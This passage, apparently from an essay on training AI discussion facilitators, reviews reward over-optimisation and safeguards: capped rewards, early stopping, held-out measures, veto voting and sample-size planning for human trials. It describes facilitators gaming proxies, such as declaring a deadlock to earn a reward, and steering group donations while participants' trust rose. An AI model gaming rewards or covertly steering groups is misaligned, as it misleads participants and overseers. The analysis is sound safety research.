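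Suppose a judge wrongly adds 1,000 points for a phrase that appears in one reply in 1,000. If the model starts using the phrase in one reply in 100, its average reward rises by 9 points, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.014. A KL penalty would outweigh that gain only if its coefficient, β, were very large. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they did not test judges of group discussions.

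Developers can also limit training by stopping before quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method from Moskovitz and colleagues for choosing when to stop. The developer first trains several models without restraint, compares their rewards with a more trusted measure, and notes the reward at which each model's quality starts to drop. In later training, the developer aims for the most cautious of these values and no higher.

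Fu and colleagues instead cap the reward itself, using an S-shaped curve. A reply that scores 3 points above a reference reply earns 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so higher scores add little. In their main experiment, replies from the model trained on the capped reward beat the starting model's in 71% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. Without any safeguard, the figure was 0.1%. Quality still fell as the reward rose with five of the seven other safeguards they tested, but averaging the weights of several reward models helped. They also found that developers could stop training when the capped reward levelled off, without needing constant outside tests.

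Early stopping can still come too late. In the medical study, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a developer who first checked at step 100 would have discovered the decline after most of it had happened. Checking a facilitator's true quality more often requires recruiting more human groups, unless simulated participants are good enough substitutes.

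### Readable rules and human approval

A written policy such as GUIDE's playbook makes some faults easier to find. The facilitator built by Liu and colleagues cites its rules, so an organiser can trace a bad message to a rule and change that rule. Reading the rules is less useful for finding what the facilitator fails to do, as with GUIDE's neglected rule about checking agreements.

A person can also approve messages before the group sees them. The deliberation platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions, because an intervention can change a conversation irreversibly. Its developers consider it safer to use AI to analyse a discussion afterwards. A reviewer could stop a false summary, but would find it harder to notice that the AI was silent too often. Human review also brings back the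 staffing problem that AI facilitators are supposed to solve, and can delay a message until the right moment has passed.

### Guaranteeing minorities some influence

For AI mediators, which choose among drafts of a group statement, voting theory offers firmer protection. The Habermas Machine gave minorities a fair weight on average, but its voting rule, the Schulze method, doesn't guarantee this in any particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a model that produces 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult.

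Chooi and colleagues propose choosing only from the *proportional veto core*, which gives each group of like-minded people a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share *t* of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the possible statements to it. Among 100 participants, any two who preferred all 99 neutral statements to the insulting one could block it, because 99% of the statements is more than the required 98%.

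A small group can apply this rule by taking turns striking out drafts. With five people and 16 drafts, each person strikes out the three they like least of those remaining, and the last draft becomes the group's statement. Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on preferences generated by ChatGPT and found that the Schulze method and simple first-choice voting could pick statements far outside the core.

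The guarantee depends on which drafts the model writes. If none of the 16 drafts mentions a minority's main concern, the minority can only veto the worst of them. If a reward model predicts people's rankings incorrectly, it could also veto the wrong drafts on their behalf. The method only lets people veto statements, so it doesn't protect them from a live facilitator that keeps changing the subject when they speak.

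### Counting disagreement as a result

Many rewards give nothing to a group that ends in honest disagreement, which encourages a facilitator to hide the disagreement. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests evaluating agreement and disagreement in the same way, by asking, among other things, whether the process allowed for either outcome, whether participants recognise the outcome as legitimate, and whether they had democratic means of reaching it.

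Zaghouani proposes that every group statement include a "tension" line naming unresolved conflicts. For the neighbours discussing their street, it might read: "We agree that the school run is dangerous, but not on whether a closure is fair to residents who can't walk far." Each participant could challenge up to three clauses per round, and those with less common views would get extra challenges. People would have to ratify the final text.

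This would discourage vague consensus, but if any report of disagreement earned a reward, a facilitator could declare a deadlock after three minutes and be rewarded as much as one that had helped people understand the conflict. A better reward would require people on each side to confirm that the report describes their view fairly. This matters particularly for summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research showing that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions.

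### Measures kept out of training

A *held-out measure* is one that developers use only to check the finished facilitator. It works best when it is a different kind of measure from the reward. In the medical study, the same judge's scores rose on one set of criteria and fell on the other, so replacing the judge would not have revealed the problem. A developer who trains on transcript scores could check the results with a hidden-profile task, or ask members privately a week later what the group decided and why.

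A held-out measure gradually loses its value if developers use it to choose between versions. For example, Yu and colleagues saved their model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on the 15 benchmarks also used to evaluate it. Selecting a version this way is a mild form of optimisation, but a developer who kept revising a facilitator until it passed a particular survey would in effect be training on that survey.

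The most informative check is a trial that randomly assigns groups to the trained facilitator or to none, or has each group try both in random order. It should compare what groups decide as well as how they talk and feel. Parisi and colleagues recommend reporting these separately, because in their charity study the facilitators shifted donations without changing overall agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where this steering occurred. The trial was not designed to have enough groups to detect steering, so a developer who wants to detect it needs to plan for a larger sample. Parisi and colleagues also excluded groups that lost members, but a release trial should count them.

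### Why a human trial is a gate and not a reward

Small improvements take many groups to detect. When every group tries both conditions, the standard formula for the number of groups is:

groups = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here *d* is the average difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The value z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Parisi and colleagues planned to detect a small effect (*d* = 0.19) with 80% power. They were comparing two facilitators with no facilitator, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by two. For a two-sided test at 2.5%, z₁ is 2.241, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842:

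(2.241 + 0.842)² / 0.19² ≈ 263.3, which rounds up to 264 groups

With three people per group, 264 groups would require 792 participants. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796, but only 225 groups finished, which lowers the power to about 73%. Their sessions lasted about 53 minutes and paid $15 an hour, so 264 complete groups would take roughly 700 hours of participants' time and cost about $10,500 in wages. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many groups.

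Larger effects are easier to detect, but estimates of their size can still be imprecise. Córdova and colleagues found a clear benefit with 46 groups in each condition, yet the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

These numbers make a human trial practical as a test that a facilitator must pass before release, but not as a reward at every training step. The medical study trained for 300 steps. Running a trial of 264 groups after each step would take nearly 240,000 participants and over $3 million in wages. Each trial would also show only whether the facilitator had helped overall, not which of its messages to change. Training can use noisier measurements than a release test can, so it would not need a full trial at each step, but developers would still need a cheaper score for most of the training.

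The gate also has to limit repeated attempts. If a developer tested 20 useless facilitators in separate trials at the 2.5% level, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would appear to help. Developers should therefore publish every trial, including failures, and confirm any success with new groups. They should also decide beforehand how much harm they would accept on each important outcome. A facilitator would pass only if the confidence interval ruled out anything worse.

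### Who should choose the measure

All of these safeguards depend on someone deciding what a good discussion is, including which standards need a minimum level and how much harm is acceptable in a trial. Participants have a strong claim to decide, since they have to live with the process. Zaghouani proposes giving their representatives a say in the weights. But participants may prefer a facilitator that never challenges them. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people can favour validation and agreement over productive disagreement, so a good process sometimes has to leave participants less satisfied.

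Organisers know what the discussion is for, but may have an interest in the result. A council that needs a quick decision, for example, has a reason to choose agreement as the measure. Parisi and colleagues warn that facilitators could come to serve organisers instead of the group. Developers are best placed to know which measures a model can exploit, but they have no special authority to decide whether a story counts as a good reason or whether consensus is the aim.

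For a citizens' assembly, participants' representatives could set the floors, organisers could publish the measure and its purpose, and developers could report how easily a model can game it. Someone with no stake in the result should run the trial. These safeguards would be excessive for a five-minute meeting, where a published default and an easy way to switch the facilitator off may be enough.

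### Should anyone train on a discussion score?

These scores go wrong easily, so one could argue that nobody should train a facilitator on any of them. Theorists disagree about what makes a discussion good, and a widely used facilitator trained on one score would spread one view of it across thousands of groups. A developer who uses only a hand-written prompt avoids the added pressure to maximise a score and keeps the instructions readable.

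Developers who avoid training on a score still rely on proxies. The chat models behind most AI facilitators have learned from people's preferences, with the drawbacks that Parisi and colleagues describe. Prompts also contain assumptions about good discussion. One of the facilitators in the charity study worked from a list of common failures, and it most often detected missing justification or premature agreement (636 times). Treating these as failures reflects a particular view of good discussion, even though the developers never turned it into a reward.

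Enríquez and colleagues call for explicit benchmarks of deliberative quality. One measure they suggest is whether a group forms a consensus, though many deliberative theorists would dispute that consensus is a sign of quality. Critics can object to a written measure much more easily than to the same preference hidden in a model's training.

This is a good reason to measure the facilitators people already use, but a weaker reason to train new ones on the results. Strongly optimising a carefully chosen proxy may do more harm than leaving an unexamined one in place without optimising it further. Training on a discussion score is justified only if human groups do better with the trained facilitator than they do with either a prompted facilitator or none.
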